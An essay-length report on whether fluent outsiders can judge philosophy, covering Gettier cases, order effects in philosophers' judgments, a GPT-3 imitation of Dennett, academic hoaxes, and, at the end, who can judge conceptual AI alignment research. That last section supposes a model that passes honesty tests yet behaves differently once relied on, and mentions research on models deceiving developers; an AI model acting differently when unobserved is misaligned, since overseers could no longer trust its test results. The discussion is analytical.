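Neither Collins and Evans nor their main critics seem to have examined philosophy as a field that someone might talk about fluently without practising. The closest case they discuss is literary criticism, which Collins and colleagues admit they can't classify. They suggest that such borderline cases may be philosophically irritating but cause no serious practical problems. That is too optimistic if an editor or funder has to decide whether a fluent non-philosopher can referee philosophy. According to *Rethinking Expertise, by Harry Collins and Robert Evans*, the National Association of Scholars' review of their 2007 book, Collins and Evans count the art critic's skill as "meta-expertise", their term for expertise about experts. A philosopher who refutes another philosopher isn't using meta-expertise, since the refutation is about the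 argument, not the person.

When philosophers do appear in this literature, they are usually the outsiders. Plaisance, for example, applies the concept to philosophers of science who learn to talk with scientists.

Over ten years Collins published about 60 papers, some 35 of them in philosophy outlets, but he says he isn't sure whether he is more a philosopher or a sociologist and probably wouldn't do very well in a philosophy exam. When he presented his work at an interdisciplinary meeting in Münster, the first comment was, "that's all very clever but what is it all for?" He took the commenter to mean that the only proper method was to sit in an armchair and work out the necessary and sufficient conditions for being an expert. If his account of himself is right, he contributes to philosophy without being fully fluent in it. The closure argument doesn't allow for that either, because it treats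 fluency and the ability to contribute as the same thing.

### Perfect fluency and ordinary fluency

The closure argument's premise about language is not enough to support its conclusion. Novelists write in English, but most fluent speakers of English can't write a good novel. Collins's remark about acquiring a practice concerns the practice of speaking, and producing an argument other philosophers have to answer takes more than being able to speak as they do.

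Conversation among philosophers, however, requires some arguing. Someone who could only report other people's positions would soon struggle at a seminar, where people ask each other how they would reply to an objection. In Collins's 2006 imitation game, nobody was allowed to ask him mathematical questions. That rule was possible because physicists can say a good deal about a detector without calculating anything. A similar rule would not work for philosophy. A judge might ask for a new counterexample to a well-known definition, and banning such requests would remove much of what philosophers talk about.

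The strong interactional hypothesis faces a difficulty in philosophy, because a test using language alone could include producing new arguments on demand. Anyone who did that as well as philosophers do would be a contributory expert, so nobody in philosophy could be the interactional-only expert the hypothesis describes.

The closure argument is therefore right about someone with perfect fluency, but only because perfect fluency in philosophy includes the ability to argue well. It doesn't cover people who are merely very fluent. Collins and Evans require, at minimum, knowing which publications a field's members find credible, and a person could learn that about philosophy without ever inventing an argument. Anyone an editor might realistically consider would fall between that minimum and perfect fluency.

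### Gettier's ten coins

Edmund Gettier's famous short paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) shows what such a person could and couldn't be expected to do. Gettier attacked the view that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

Gettier assumed that people can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if someone is justified in believing one thing, and correctly deduces another from it, they are justified in believing the second thing too.

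He then described two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is true, he believes it and he is justified in believing it, so according to the definition he knows it. But he is right only by luck, and most readers agree with Gettier that he doesn't know it.

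A fluent reader who has never published any philosophy can check Gettier's case. The conclusion follows from what Smith believes about Jones, and the two assumptions make Smith justified in believing it. The reader then only has to decide whether Smith knows it. Landes (2020), in *Philosophy and Philosophy*, argues that readers of philosophy learn from each other by something like pointing, so the support for their beliefs depends on the reasons they find for themselves. Landes even thinks that Gettier's argument, if Gettier gave one, was bad. If Landes is right, a careful outsider who sees why Smith lacks knowledge is as well placed as a philosopher who sees the same thing.

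The case was harder to think of than to check, but the hard part was having the idea for the first time. The two assumptions give a recipe for more cases, which is to start with a justified false belief and deduce something from it that happens to be true. Suppose a passenger has a timetable showing that her train leaves from platform 4. She concludes that it leaves from an even-numbered platform, and she is right, because the company has moved it to platform 6. Almost anyone who has understood Gettier's paper could invent an example like this, but nobody would publish it, because it teaches philosophers nothing they didn't learn in 1963.

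Seeing that such a case matters takes a different kind of knowledge. Bertrand Russell had already described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. Cambridge University Press's blog calls this a similar puzzle and traces it to Russell's 1948 book *Human Knowledge*. Russell's example appeared fifteen years before Gettier's 1963 paper but didn't have the same effect. *The maturation of the Gettier problem* argues that the problem's importance doesn't depend on whether Gettier's examples were new. Gettier aimed his examples at a definition that other philosophers were defending. A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm had both published versions of it in the 1950s.

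Gettier's example would not have worked in an earlier period. *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"* explains that, on an older conception, knowledge had to be deduced from self-evident truths. A belief that met this standard couldn't be false, so Gettier could not have started with a justified false belief.

A person who spends years talking to philosophers should learn which definitions they currently defend, but would also pick up their mistakes. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, reports that today's epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) assume the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge began with Gettier. Verhaegh traces the search to British debates in the 1940s and 1950s. An outsider perfectly fluent in epistemologists' talk would presumably repeat their mistake about where the search began.

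### Three gaps that may remain

Gettier's paper suggests that a practising philosopher might be better than a fluent outsider at producing new arguments, finding hidden flaws, and sensing which arguments are important.

The gap between talking and doing is probably smallest in sensing importance, because importance in philosophy depends heavily on the state of the debate, and conversation is a good way to learn that. The gap is probably largest in producing arguments, though this might seem not to matter here, since a referee only has to judge the author's work.

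In philosophy, though, a referee often can't find a hidden flaw without producing something new. A physicist can sometimes catch an error by repeating a calculation with steps every physicist knows. There were no such steps for finding the flaw in Ayer's and Chisholm's definitions. Somebody had to invent a counterexample, so Gettier's paper was a contribution to philosophy that could also have served as a referee's report on their books. A fluent outsider in 1962 could have listed every objection philosophers were discussing and still have approved the definitions.

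This is a strong reason to doubt that fluency is enough to judge whether philosophical work is correct, but it is weaker than it looks, because many practising philosophers had also read the definition without seeing its flaw. Gettier's example shows that someone who did philosophy could find the flaw. It doesn't show that a typical philosopher refereeing Ayer's book would have been much more likely to find it than a well-read outsider. We would need to know how much philosophers' judgment improves with practice to establish that.

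### Whether philosophers are experts

*There's learned philosophers but not philosophical experts*, a forum post, argues that philosophy has no experts because expertise requires an established body of knowledge. According to the post, we don't understand consciousness well enough for anyone to be an expert on it, though someone can be an expert on the arguments about it. In this report's terms, philosophers would have only interactional expertise in each other's discussions.

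Several commenters objected that expertise can be a skill instead of a body of knowledge. Their examples were disciplined reasoning, inventing counterexamples, and judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. One added that a person can judge whether a conclusion follows without knowing whether the premises are true. So a referee might reliably catch invalid arguments and still have no special ability to recognise a false premise.

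Frodeman (2017), a professional philosopher, raises similar doubts in *Socratics and Anti-Socratics*. He denies being an expert, in the current sense of the word, on any part of philosophy. He thinks philosophers can claim expertise only because they have divided their subject into specialties such as ethics, logic and the philosophy of language. If so, an ethicist who referees a paper on logic relies largely on general training and whatever fluency they have acquired.

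Frodeman's example is the dispute over an article that Rebecca Tuvel published in the philosophy journal *Hypatia* in 2017. More than 800 people signed a letter asking the journal to retract it. Some critics said she didn't know the field's discussion well enough, because she hadn't cited enough of the relevant literature. Others said she lacked personal experience of the oppression she was writing about, which no amount of discussion could provide. Tuvel described herself as a specialist in the subject and the journal had accepted her paper, so philosophers disagreed about who was qualified to write on it.

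### Judgments that depend on the order of the questions

Since about 2000, experimental philosophers have used surveys to study how people respond to thought experiments like Gettier's. When they found that irrelevant details affected the answers, defenders of traditional philosophy pointed out that most respondents had no training in philosophy. Timothy Williamson gave a version of this reply in *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011), arguing that training should make philosophers more careful about the details of a case, and that critics of traditional philosophy had to show otherwise.

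For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral scenarios to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, about 750 other academics and nearly 1,400 non-academics. In one scenario, somebody saves five people by diverting a runaway rail car onto a track where it kills one. In another, somebody saves five by pushing one person into its path. People who have just considered the pushing tend to judge the diversion more harshly than people who consider the diversion first.

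The effects of order were about as large for philosophers as for the other two groups. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers then endorsed, so even a careful reader of their conclusions would be reading views that depended partly on chance.

Effects like these put a lower limit on how often people are wrong. If the share of philosophers who condemn an action rises by 20 percentage points when they see the scenarios in a different order, their error rates in the two orders must also differ by 20 points, because the order can't change the correct answer. The average error rate across the two orders is therefore at least 10%, and it could be much higher because people can be wrong in both.

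Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), with nearly 500 philosophers and more than 900 other academics. This time they also varied whether a problem described the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers were again as easily influenced as the other academics. Making them wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't help, nor did having a stable opinion beforehand or claiming expertise on the issue.

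Regina Rini objected in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* (2015) that philosophers and non-philosophers weren't doing the same task. The scenarios were familiar only to the philosophers, who might have been remembering old opinions or thinking about the literature while everyone else responded to a new puzzle. This is a fair criticism of comparing the groups, but it doesn't explain why an expert's remembered opinion should depend on which scenario came first.

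Other defenders deny that philosophers rely on such immediate reactions. Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen, whom Landes discusses, studied how philosophers presented famous thought experiments in print and concluded that they argued for their verdicts. Landes replies that what an author wrote matters less than how readers respond to it, and the surveys collect that kind of evidence. But philosophers spend years discussing a case and hearing objections to their views. A survey that takes a few minutes can't show whether this corrects the effects of order.

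Philosophers did somewhat better in Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann's *Intuitive expertise and intuitions about knowledge* (2016), which found that epistemologists' verdicts on cases about knowledge were superior to other people's in some respects. In one well-known type of case, a traveller looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fake ones and believes that it is a barn. The usual view in the literature was that the traveller doesn't know this, but the epistemologists tended to answer that he does. An outsider who had learned the literature's view would therefore have been wrong about what the experts themselves thought.

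None of these studies included a group of fluent non-philosophers, but they suggest that such people would need little improvement to match professional philosophers at quick verdicts on moral cases.

### What decision theorists say about Newcomb's problem

We can use Newcomb's problem to compare philosophers who specialise in a question with those who don't. In the problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the person would take both.

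If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box will receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both will receive $11,000. That looks like a decisive reason to take one box. The argument for taking both is that the predictor has already acted, so the person's choice can't change what is in the opaque box. Whether that box holds a million dollars or nothing, taking both yields $1,000 more.

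Running the experiment could not settle the disagreement over Newcomb's problem, because both sides expect the people who take one box to leave richer. Those who favour taking both boxes say the predictor is rewarding irrational people.

David Bourget and David Chalmers included the problem in the PhilPapers surveys, which ask professional philosophers their views on many questions. They reported the 2009 results in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014) and the 2020 results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). The last column below leaves out everyone who did not choose an answer, including people who didn't know the problem well enough.

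| Respondents | Two boxes | One box | Other answers | Two boxes, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers, 2009 | 31% | 21% | 47% | 60% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 70% |
| All philosophers, 2020 | 39% | 31% | 30% | 56% |

The survey is only weak evidence that studying the problem leads people to favour taking both boxes. Decision theorists were twice as likely as philosophers in general to favour that answer, but most of the difference comes from the many non-specialists who didn't choose. Among those who did, 70% of decision theorists and 60% of all philosophers favoured two boxes. The survey had only about thirty decision theorists, so a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance.

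If the difference is real, decision theorists may have thought harder about the problem and found better reasons. Or people who already favoured taking both boxes may have been more likely to enter the field, or students may have adopted their teachers' view. Asking students before and after a course in decision theory would help to separate these explanations. If selection is responsible, the students who go on to specialise should favour two boxes before the course starts. If students are copying their teachers, those taught by people who favour one box should move towards one box. If students move towards two boxes whatever their teacher believes, skill would be the better explanation, though two-boxing might just be easier to defend in a classroom.

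If one answer is correct, the figures also show that at least 26% of the decision theorists chose the wrong one, or 61% if the correct answer is to take one box. A fluent outsider could learn that most specialists favour two boxes, and could give both sides' arguments accurately. But on this question, deferring to a specialist is a poor substitute for judging the arguments. Landes thinks the same is true of philosophy as a whole, because equally qualified people disagree too much for readers to gain knowledge by taking an author's word.

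### Better talkers or less reliable doers

The gap between talking philosophy and doing it could narrow because fluent outsiders judge research as well as good philosophers do, or because philosophers judge it no better than fluent outsiders. An imitation game or a comparison of the two groups' verdicts might give the same result in either case, but the two cases have very different consequences for an editor.

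Suppose philosophers notice nine out of every ten serious flaws in the papers they referee. If fluent outsiders also notice nine, the editor can trust either. If both notice only five, they are still equally good, and the editor might reasonably choose whichever referee is cheaper or quicker. But a favourable report from either would be weak evidence that a paper was sound. The editor would have reason to trust outsiders only after finding that they meet a high standard, not just that they match philosophers.

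The evidence about philosophy is mixed. Fluent outsiders can probably check an argument as well as philosophers can when somebody has already set it out, as in Gettier's paper. In the studies of moral scenarios, philosophers' judgments were no more stable than those of people with no training, which suggests that the standard among philosophers is low. None of these studies measured how well either group finds hidden flaws, the task where practice seems most likely to help.

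If both groups turn out to be unreliable, the editor could ask one referee from each. Two referees who each missed half the flaws would together miss only a quarter, provided their mistakes were independent. But the order of the moral scenarios shifted the judgments of philosophers and everyone else in the same direction, so on questions like those an outsider would often repeat the philosopher's mistake. An outsider from another discipline might be more useful for checking an argument's factual premises, because the outsider may know relevant facts that the philosopher doesn't.

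## Imitation philosophy and hoax papers before expert readers

Even if philosophers often miss hidden flaws, they might still notice when a text only sounds like philosophy. One group of researchers tested a similar ability by mixing a philosopher's answers with a language model's. Hoaxers have run a cruder test in other fields that rely largely on argument, submitting papers they considered worthless to journals. Most of these expert readers contribute to the field themselves, so a lack of practice doesn't explain their mistakes.

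### A language model trained on Daniel Dennett

Daniel Dennett was an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as the self, free will and God, and he wrote answers of 40 to 122 words. They then asked the model the same questions and kept four answers to each. They discarded answers that were too short, and two for other reasons, but never chose an answer for its quality.

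Schwitzgebel and colleagues recruited 425 people in three groups. Readers saw five answers to a question and had to pick Dennett's, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Readers | Number | Background | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 68% had read over 1,000 pages of his work | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 57% had advanced degrees in philosophy | 48% |
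| Ordinary participants | 98 | 67% had taken no philosophy classes | 24% |

The ordinary participants answered only five questions each, and had to pick out the answer by "the actual human philosopher". They were right 24% of the time, which is close enough to the 20% expected from guessing to be luck. The experts did far better, but Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected them to be right at least 80% of the time. People who recognised Dennett's answer on four questions in ten and guessed on the rest would have scored about the same as the experts.

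Part of the experts' success came from how the answers named people, which had little to do with philosophy. The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett had called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used their surnames or, in one answer, only pronouns. On the other eight questions, the experts were right about 44% of the time.

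On two questions, more experts chose one of the machine's answers than chose Dennett's. One was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts picked this answer. Of the machine's answers, eleven experts picked one saying that some robots already have beliefs, and eight picked another.

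The experts' knowledge may have misled them here. In his early work, Dennett seemed fairly willing to attribute beliefs to machines, and he later told the researchers he wished he had added a sentence about chess computers being agents of a very limited sort. The experts apparently chose the answer his books had led them to expect. Ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, picked his own answer 38% of the time, compared with 20% for the experts. However, the numbers are small and the two groups had different instructions.

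The other question was whether human beings have free will. Eight experts chose Dennett's answer, that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them has free will. Eleven chose a machine answer that called the question complex and mentioned one kind of freedom, not being physically constrained, without saying whether we have free will. Mentioning that kind of freedom is standard among philosophers who think, as Dennett did, that we could be free even if physical causes determine everything we do.

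### Recognising an author and judging an argument

The readers had to identify who wrote an answer, not judge its quality. An expert who picked a machine answer because it was better argued than Dennett's would have lost a point, while noticing the word "Dave" would have earned one. Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat the test as an indirect measure of quality, assuming that text experts can't distinguish from a leading philosopher's must be fairly good. That is doubtful for single paragraphs, which mostly state a position and have little room to defend it, so a good philosopher's may be no deeper than anyone else's.

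A few of the machine's answers give some evidence of how readers respond to bad reasoning. One answer was an argument that a chess computer doesn't have some "extra wonderful" kind of internal representation that human beings lack. Nobody had suggested that it did, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues call thinking so a mistake few people would make. The argument was odd, but it was in Dennett's style and about one of his favourite subjects, and eight experts, a third of the total, took it for his.

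Ordinary participants could apparently spot a contradiction, but a grand, vague claim sounded like philosophy to them. One answer about animal suffering said that you can't treat a dog badly, and in the next sentence that you can. Experts rated its resemblance to Dennett at 1.2 out of 5, and ordinary participants rated its resemblance to a real philosopher at 2.2. Another answer called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". The experts gave that 1.2 as well, presumably because they knew Dennett would never say such a thing, but the ordinary participants gave it 3.6.

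A better test of judgment would hide the authors' names, plant faults in some of the arguments, and ask readers which ones fail and where. It could also let readers question the authors. Schwitzgebel and colleagues assume that experts would have identified the model in a real conversation, and they stress that their experiment was not a Turing test. The physicists who couldn't tell Harry Collins from a fellow physicist could not question him either. Referees are usually in the same position, since they get a finished text and can question its author only through the editor.

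### Machine-written arguments since GPT-3

The 51% figure is dated, because GPT-3 is far weaker than current models. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, still relies on the Dennett experiment when it considers whether they can match professional philosophers. Newer models write better, but readers have also had several years of practice at recognising machine prose, so we can't assume that experts would score lower today.

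*Argument Collapse* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a text adds anything. It compares essays by language models with essays by people in 195 New York Times debates, which are about public affairs, not philosophy. Within a debate, 65.3% of main arguments appeared only once among the human essays, compared with 3.4% among essays by models given no special instructions. In a second set of longer essays, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. Of the models' arguments, 77% overlapped substantially with a human argument from the same debate.

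Someone who read only one of the machine essays would therefore find its argument reasonable. They would notice the problem only if they had read the others or knew the debate well enough to recognise the argument as familiar. A fluent outsider should be good at recognising familiar arguments, because years of conversation teach a person what everybody has already said. However, an unusual argument can also be a bad one, and the comparison is a little unfair to the models. Editors presumably invite writers they expect to disagree, while each model wrote without knowing what the others would say.

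### Sokal's parody of cultural studies

In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published an article in *Social Text*, a leading American journal of cultural studies, and then revealed that it was a parody. Sokal explained in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that he wanted to know whether the journal would publish nonsense if it sounded good and flattered the editors' political views.

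In his article, Sokal claimed that quantum gravity, a still speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, supports progressive politics. He linked equality in feminist politics to the axiom of equality in set theory, which is only the rule that two sets are identical if they have the same members. He wrote the physics and mathematics so that any undergraduate in either subject would recognize the article as a spoof.

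The editors had no training in physics and consulted no physicist. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Sokal affair*, the journal didn't use peer review at the time. Their failure to notice the scientific mistakes therefore tells us little about how well they judged their own field. Sokal's more serious charge, which readers could judge without knowing physics, was that the article contained no logical sequence of thought, only citations, wordplay and strained analogies.

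In Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a collection of letters about the hoax, comparative literature professor Franco Moretti quotes the editors as having taken the article for "the earnest attempt by a professional scientist" to find support in postmodern philosophy. They seem to have been partly judging the author. Gravitational-wave physicists also do this when they look up who wrote a strange paper, and it usually works for them. But here the author's credentials were real and the article wasn't serious.

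The sociologist Steve Fuller, who had an article in the same issue, admitted that he hadn't detected the hoax either, but he hadn't been impressed by Sokal's article. He thought Sokal had "vast erudition in cultural studies" but knew too little about the history of physics, since scientists had made many of the same points before relativity and quantum theory. Fuller missed the hoax but still had a sensible criticism of the article, so a reader who misses a hoax has not necessarily judged the work badly.

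One article at one journal supports only a limited conclusion. Sokal called his experiment "admittedly uncontrolled" and later wrote that it proved only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty. Physics World's *Reality is not a hoax*, published a year after the affair, took a similar view.

### Twenty papers in ten months

James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose tried a larger hoax in 2017 and 2018 on gender studies and related fields, which they call "grievance studies" because they believe these fields put political grievances ahead of truth. Their own report, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo Magazine, 2018), is openly hostile to these fields. It lists every hoax paper and what happened to it.

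The hoaxers wrote 20 papers. By the time they went public, journals had accepted seven and published four of those, and the hoaxers had given up on six others. They thought the remaining seven still had a chance of acceptance, though journals had already rejected some of these at least once, and guessed that journals would eventually have accepted at least ten papers in all. The project looks less successful if we count the journals' final decisions instead of the papers, because 14 of the 21 decisions were rejections.

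Their first attempts were obvious nonsense and failed. By November 2017 they had concluded that they were wrong to expect highly regarded journals in these fields to publish such papers. They then set out to become fluent in the "language and customs" of the academic culture they were studying, and began to write papers that looked much more like the existing literature. Within a few months, the share of their papers that editors sent out for review rose from zero to 94%.

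*A beginner's manual to grievance gibberish*, written for Standpoint in 2019, describes the hoaxers' method. It advises a writer to learn the field's main concepts and who promotes them, then pick an absurd conclusion and search for published papers that seem to support it. The writer should also cite something critical of the main sources, to seem engaged with the debate, and confess their own privilege. When referees object, the writer should agree with everything and go further. The hoaxers received more than 40 reports from editors and referees. The questions came slowly and in writing, and the hoaxers learned from them what to say next time, even though having to answer questions should make a pretender easier to catch.

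Journals also invited the hoaxers four times to review other people's papers, but the hoaxers declined for ethical reasons. The editors had taken them for genuine contributors because of papers they wrote within a year of starting, and would have relied on them to judge research.

### Whether the hoaxers were only talking

The hoaxers argue roughly that they had learned to write like members of these fields but had nothing to contribute, and that expert readers accepted their papers as contributions anyway. They conclude that people who contribute to these fields can't tell fluent talk from sound work.

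The conclusion depends on the accepted papers being bad, and they differed a good deal in what a referee could check.

| Subject of accepted paper | Journal | Mainly consisted of |
|---|---|---|
| Rape culture in dog parks | *Gender, Place and Culture* | Invented observations |
| Men at restaurants with sexualised waitresses | *Sex Roles* | Invented fieldwork |
| Straight men and sex toys | *Sexuality and Culture* | Invented data |
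| Bodybuilding for fat people | *Fat Studies* | Argument |
| The ethics of hoaxes | *Hypatia* | Argument |
| Solidarity among feminists | *Affilia* | Argument |
| Feminist spirituality | *Journal of Poetry Therapy* | Poetry and invented memoir |

The first three are poor evidence about judging arguments. Lagerspetz (2020), in *"The Grievance Studies Affair" Project*, found that the hoaxers did better with papers that claimed to report data. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Paul Boghossian (not the Boghossian of the 2018 hoax) had given a possible reason in their letter to Lingua Franca about Sokal. A referee generally has to take an experimental report on trust, but can judge a theoretical argument from the text. But the dog-park paper, which the journal chose as one of twelve leading pieces for its 25th anniversary, claimed that its author had inspected the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs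 while questioning their owners. A referee could have doubted that claim without checking the data.

Papers made of argument raise a different problem, because a person can write a decent argument for a view they think ridiculous. The thesis of the *Hypatia* paper was that hoaxes against social justice scholarship are unethical, ignorant and a way of protecting privilege. Plenty of people sincerely hold something like this. For instance, the gender studies scholars Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018) place the 2018 project in a longer history of attacks on scholarship about gender, sexuality and race. If one of them had written the same paper sincerely, its reasoning would have been no better or worse.

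Sokal defended his hoax by asking why it should matter that an author doesn't believe his argument. He seems right that it doesn't, but then an author's private opinion that a paper is rubbish doesn't make it rubbish either. We can check that Sokal's remarks about set theory were nonsense by looking up the axiom, but we have no such check for an essay about the ethics of satire.

There is also some doubt about how bad the worst papers were. The hoaxers based the *Affilia* paper on a chapter of *Mein Kampf*. *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* disputes their claim that they got Hitler's text accepted by changing a few words, and accuses them of exaggerating what other accepted papers recommended. If they rewrote the chapter thoroughly enough, the result may have been an ordinary essay on solidarity. No journal accepted the paper containing their best-known example of cruelty,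 a proposal to make privileged students sit on the floor in chains. *Hypatia* considered it, and the hoaxers' own list records three decisions to "reject and resubmit".

Lagerspetz thinks the line between a hoax and a serious paper gradually blurred. The hoaxers had studied neighbouring disciplines, followed the referees' advice, and fairly quickly learned to write acceptable articles. On this reading, some of the referees weren't fooled, because the hoaxers had become modest contributors without wanting to. The closure argument would lead us to expect this in a field where the work consists of arguing. Someone could test this reading by taking the hoax papers that consist of argument, mixing them with ordinary articles from the same journals, and giving them to readers who haven't heard of the affair. But if those readers rated the hoaxes as highly as the other articles, the hoaxers would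 say that this was their point, and we would need readers from outside these fields to judge whether the papers as a whole were any good.

### Comparing the hoaxes with other fields

These results don't show that the targeted fields are worse than others, because the hoaxers sent no matching set of papers to, say, economics or chemistry journals. Sociology journals rejected every hoax paper they received, but they didn't receive the same papers as the journals that accepted one. We also don't know how often these journals accept sincere newcomers' work, so seven acceptances in 21 decisions could be high or low.

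Technical journals have accepted hoaxes as well. In 2013 John Bohannon, a correspondent for *Science*, sent papers with obvious scientific errors to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a fee, and 157 accepted them. Those journals have a financial reason to accept papers, which is why Lindsay and his colleagues avoided paying to publish. The comparison is therefore a weak defence of *Hypatia*, but it does show that experiments and calculations don't protect a journal if its referees don't check them.

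Some of the referees in 2018 did their job well. One at *Porn Studies* told the authors to remove their statistics because quantitative analysis of four people made no sense. A referee at *Feminist Theory* was "extremely sympathetic" to the argument and politics of the solidarity paper but wouldn't recommend it. Lagerspetz also found that journals with higher impact factors, whose articles are cited more often, were more likely to reject the hoaxes.

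The hoaxers' report quotes many warm remarks from referees, but some of these come from rejections. David Schieber reviewed a rejected paper that called private sexual fantasies a form of violence, and he complained that the hoaxers had used his attempt to be helpful as evidence against his field. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to referees who were ready to see a hoax published. Two referees approved a paper on feminism and AI safety that the hoaxers describe as dense and incoherent, and asked only for a shorter text in the journal's format.

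### Who noticed

People who don't contribute to the field were the first to catch the dog-park paper. A Twitter account that mocks bad scholarship drew attention to it in July 2018, and journalists then discovered that neither the author nor her institute existed. The journal asked her to prove her identity only after that. Lagerspetz concludes that the scientific community uncovers fraud in the long run, which seems generous to scientists in this case. But an account that exists to ridicule papers would presumably ridicule some honest ones too, so catching one fake isn't evidence of good judgment unless we know how many sound papers it also mocked.

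Nearly all of the Dennett experts, the editors of *Social Text* and the referees of 2018 did the kind of work they were reading, or something close to it. Contributing to a field evidently doesn't guarantee that a person can tell a sound text from one that is merely fluent, or even a human's text from a machine's. It may still help, but these cases don't show how much, because nobody gave the same texts to people who were fluent in the field but had never contributed to it.

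Fluent outsiders might well have made the same mistakes. The contributors seem to have relied on a familiar style, the expected citations, the right opinions and, in Sokal's case, a real professor's name. An outsider learns to recognise these by talking with people in the field. Nagel and Paul Boghossian could explain what was wrong with Sokal's mathematics because they knew what the axioms meant, which they would not have learned from either discussing or practising cultural studies. They also had the advantage of writing after Sokal had confessed.

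## Who can judge conceptual alignment research

Suppose a company's AI model has passed nearly all of ten thousand honesty tests. The company then trains a more capable model in much the same way, and it passes the same tests. Do these results show that the new model will behave well once people rely on it?

If the company releases the model to find out whether it behaves the same way outside tests, the model might do serious harm before anyone could stop it. Running more tests helps only if the model does behave the same way, which the company doesn't yet know. So someone has to argue that the tests are or aren't a good guide, and someone else has to decide whether the argument is sound.

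AI alignment means making AI systems do what people want. Conceptual alignment research is the part that relies on argument, because nobody can readily check it by experiment or formal proof. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, describes it as theoretical or "judgement-driven" work on what alignment researchers are aiming for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's examples, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), include Nick Bostrom's early case for worrying about the problem, attempts to define agency, and Google DeepMind's account of its overall approach to safety.

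### Why the judging falls to people

AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of their alignment research. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *Yapay zeka kendini geliştirmeye başlarsa ne olacak?* that OpenAI wants to develop an automated AI researcher and says alignment work could be one of its main uses. OpenAI also warns that AI systems are more likely to become misaligned if people can no longer understand or oversee the research. Carlsmith supports automating alignment research because building very powerful AI safely may take a huge amount of it, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

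Automated research already works fairly well where benchmarks can be used to judge the results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how its model Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. Claude improved the benchmark results for all ten without making the models less capable. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reports that the best of these methods also outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The comparison favours Claude somewhat, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. But Claude did no better when it started from the researchers' ideas.

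Nobody had to judge Claude's arguments to get this result, because benchmark scores determined which methods were better. A benchmark can show that a model lies less often in a set of scenarios, but not whether those scenarios cover the lies that matter. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though researchers can now measure many failures.

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that judgment of this sort now limits progress more than technical work does. Researchers have to turn a vague worry into a precise question, then decide whether the question still captures the worry. Africa thinks AI can help suggest formulations but can't yet replace people in judging them. Africa, who works in the field, forecast in March 2026 that this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

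If the plan succeeds, experienced alignment researchers may gradually become like Harry Collins. A researcher who stopped running experiments and only read what AI systems wrote would still be fluent, but would be judging a kind of work they no longer did. Collins could at least correct his out-of-date beliefs by talking to the physicists, whereas a reviewer of automated research might have mostly the AI systems to ask.

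### Scores, experiments and reflection

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people can check it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a score has improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Test predictions, interpret experiments, check mathematics | Finding out whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer |
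| Conceptual research | Think and argue | Deciding whether the available evidence shows that a new model is safe |

The division depends on how people check the work, not how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A question can also change categories. Researchers once relied mostly on argument to discuss whether AI systems might deceive their developers, but they can now test some of those ideas on real models.

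Carlsmith considers human reflection a weak check because of its record. People have disagreed about philosophy and politics for a very long time, and much more persistently than scientists disagree about well-tested theories. In conceptual research, people think, argue and reach a view, but then get no answer that shows whether they were right. Sometimes an answer will come, but too late. For example, a company deciding what to do today can't wait to see whether a forecast about AI in 2035 turns out to be true.

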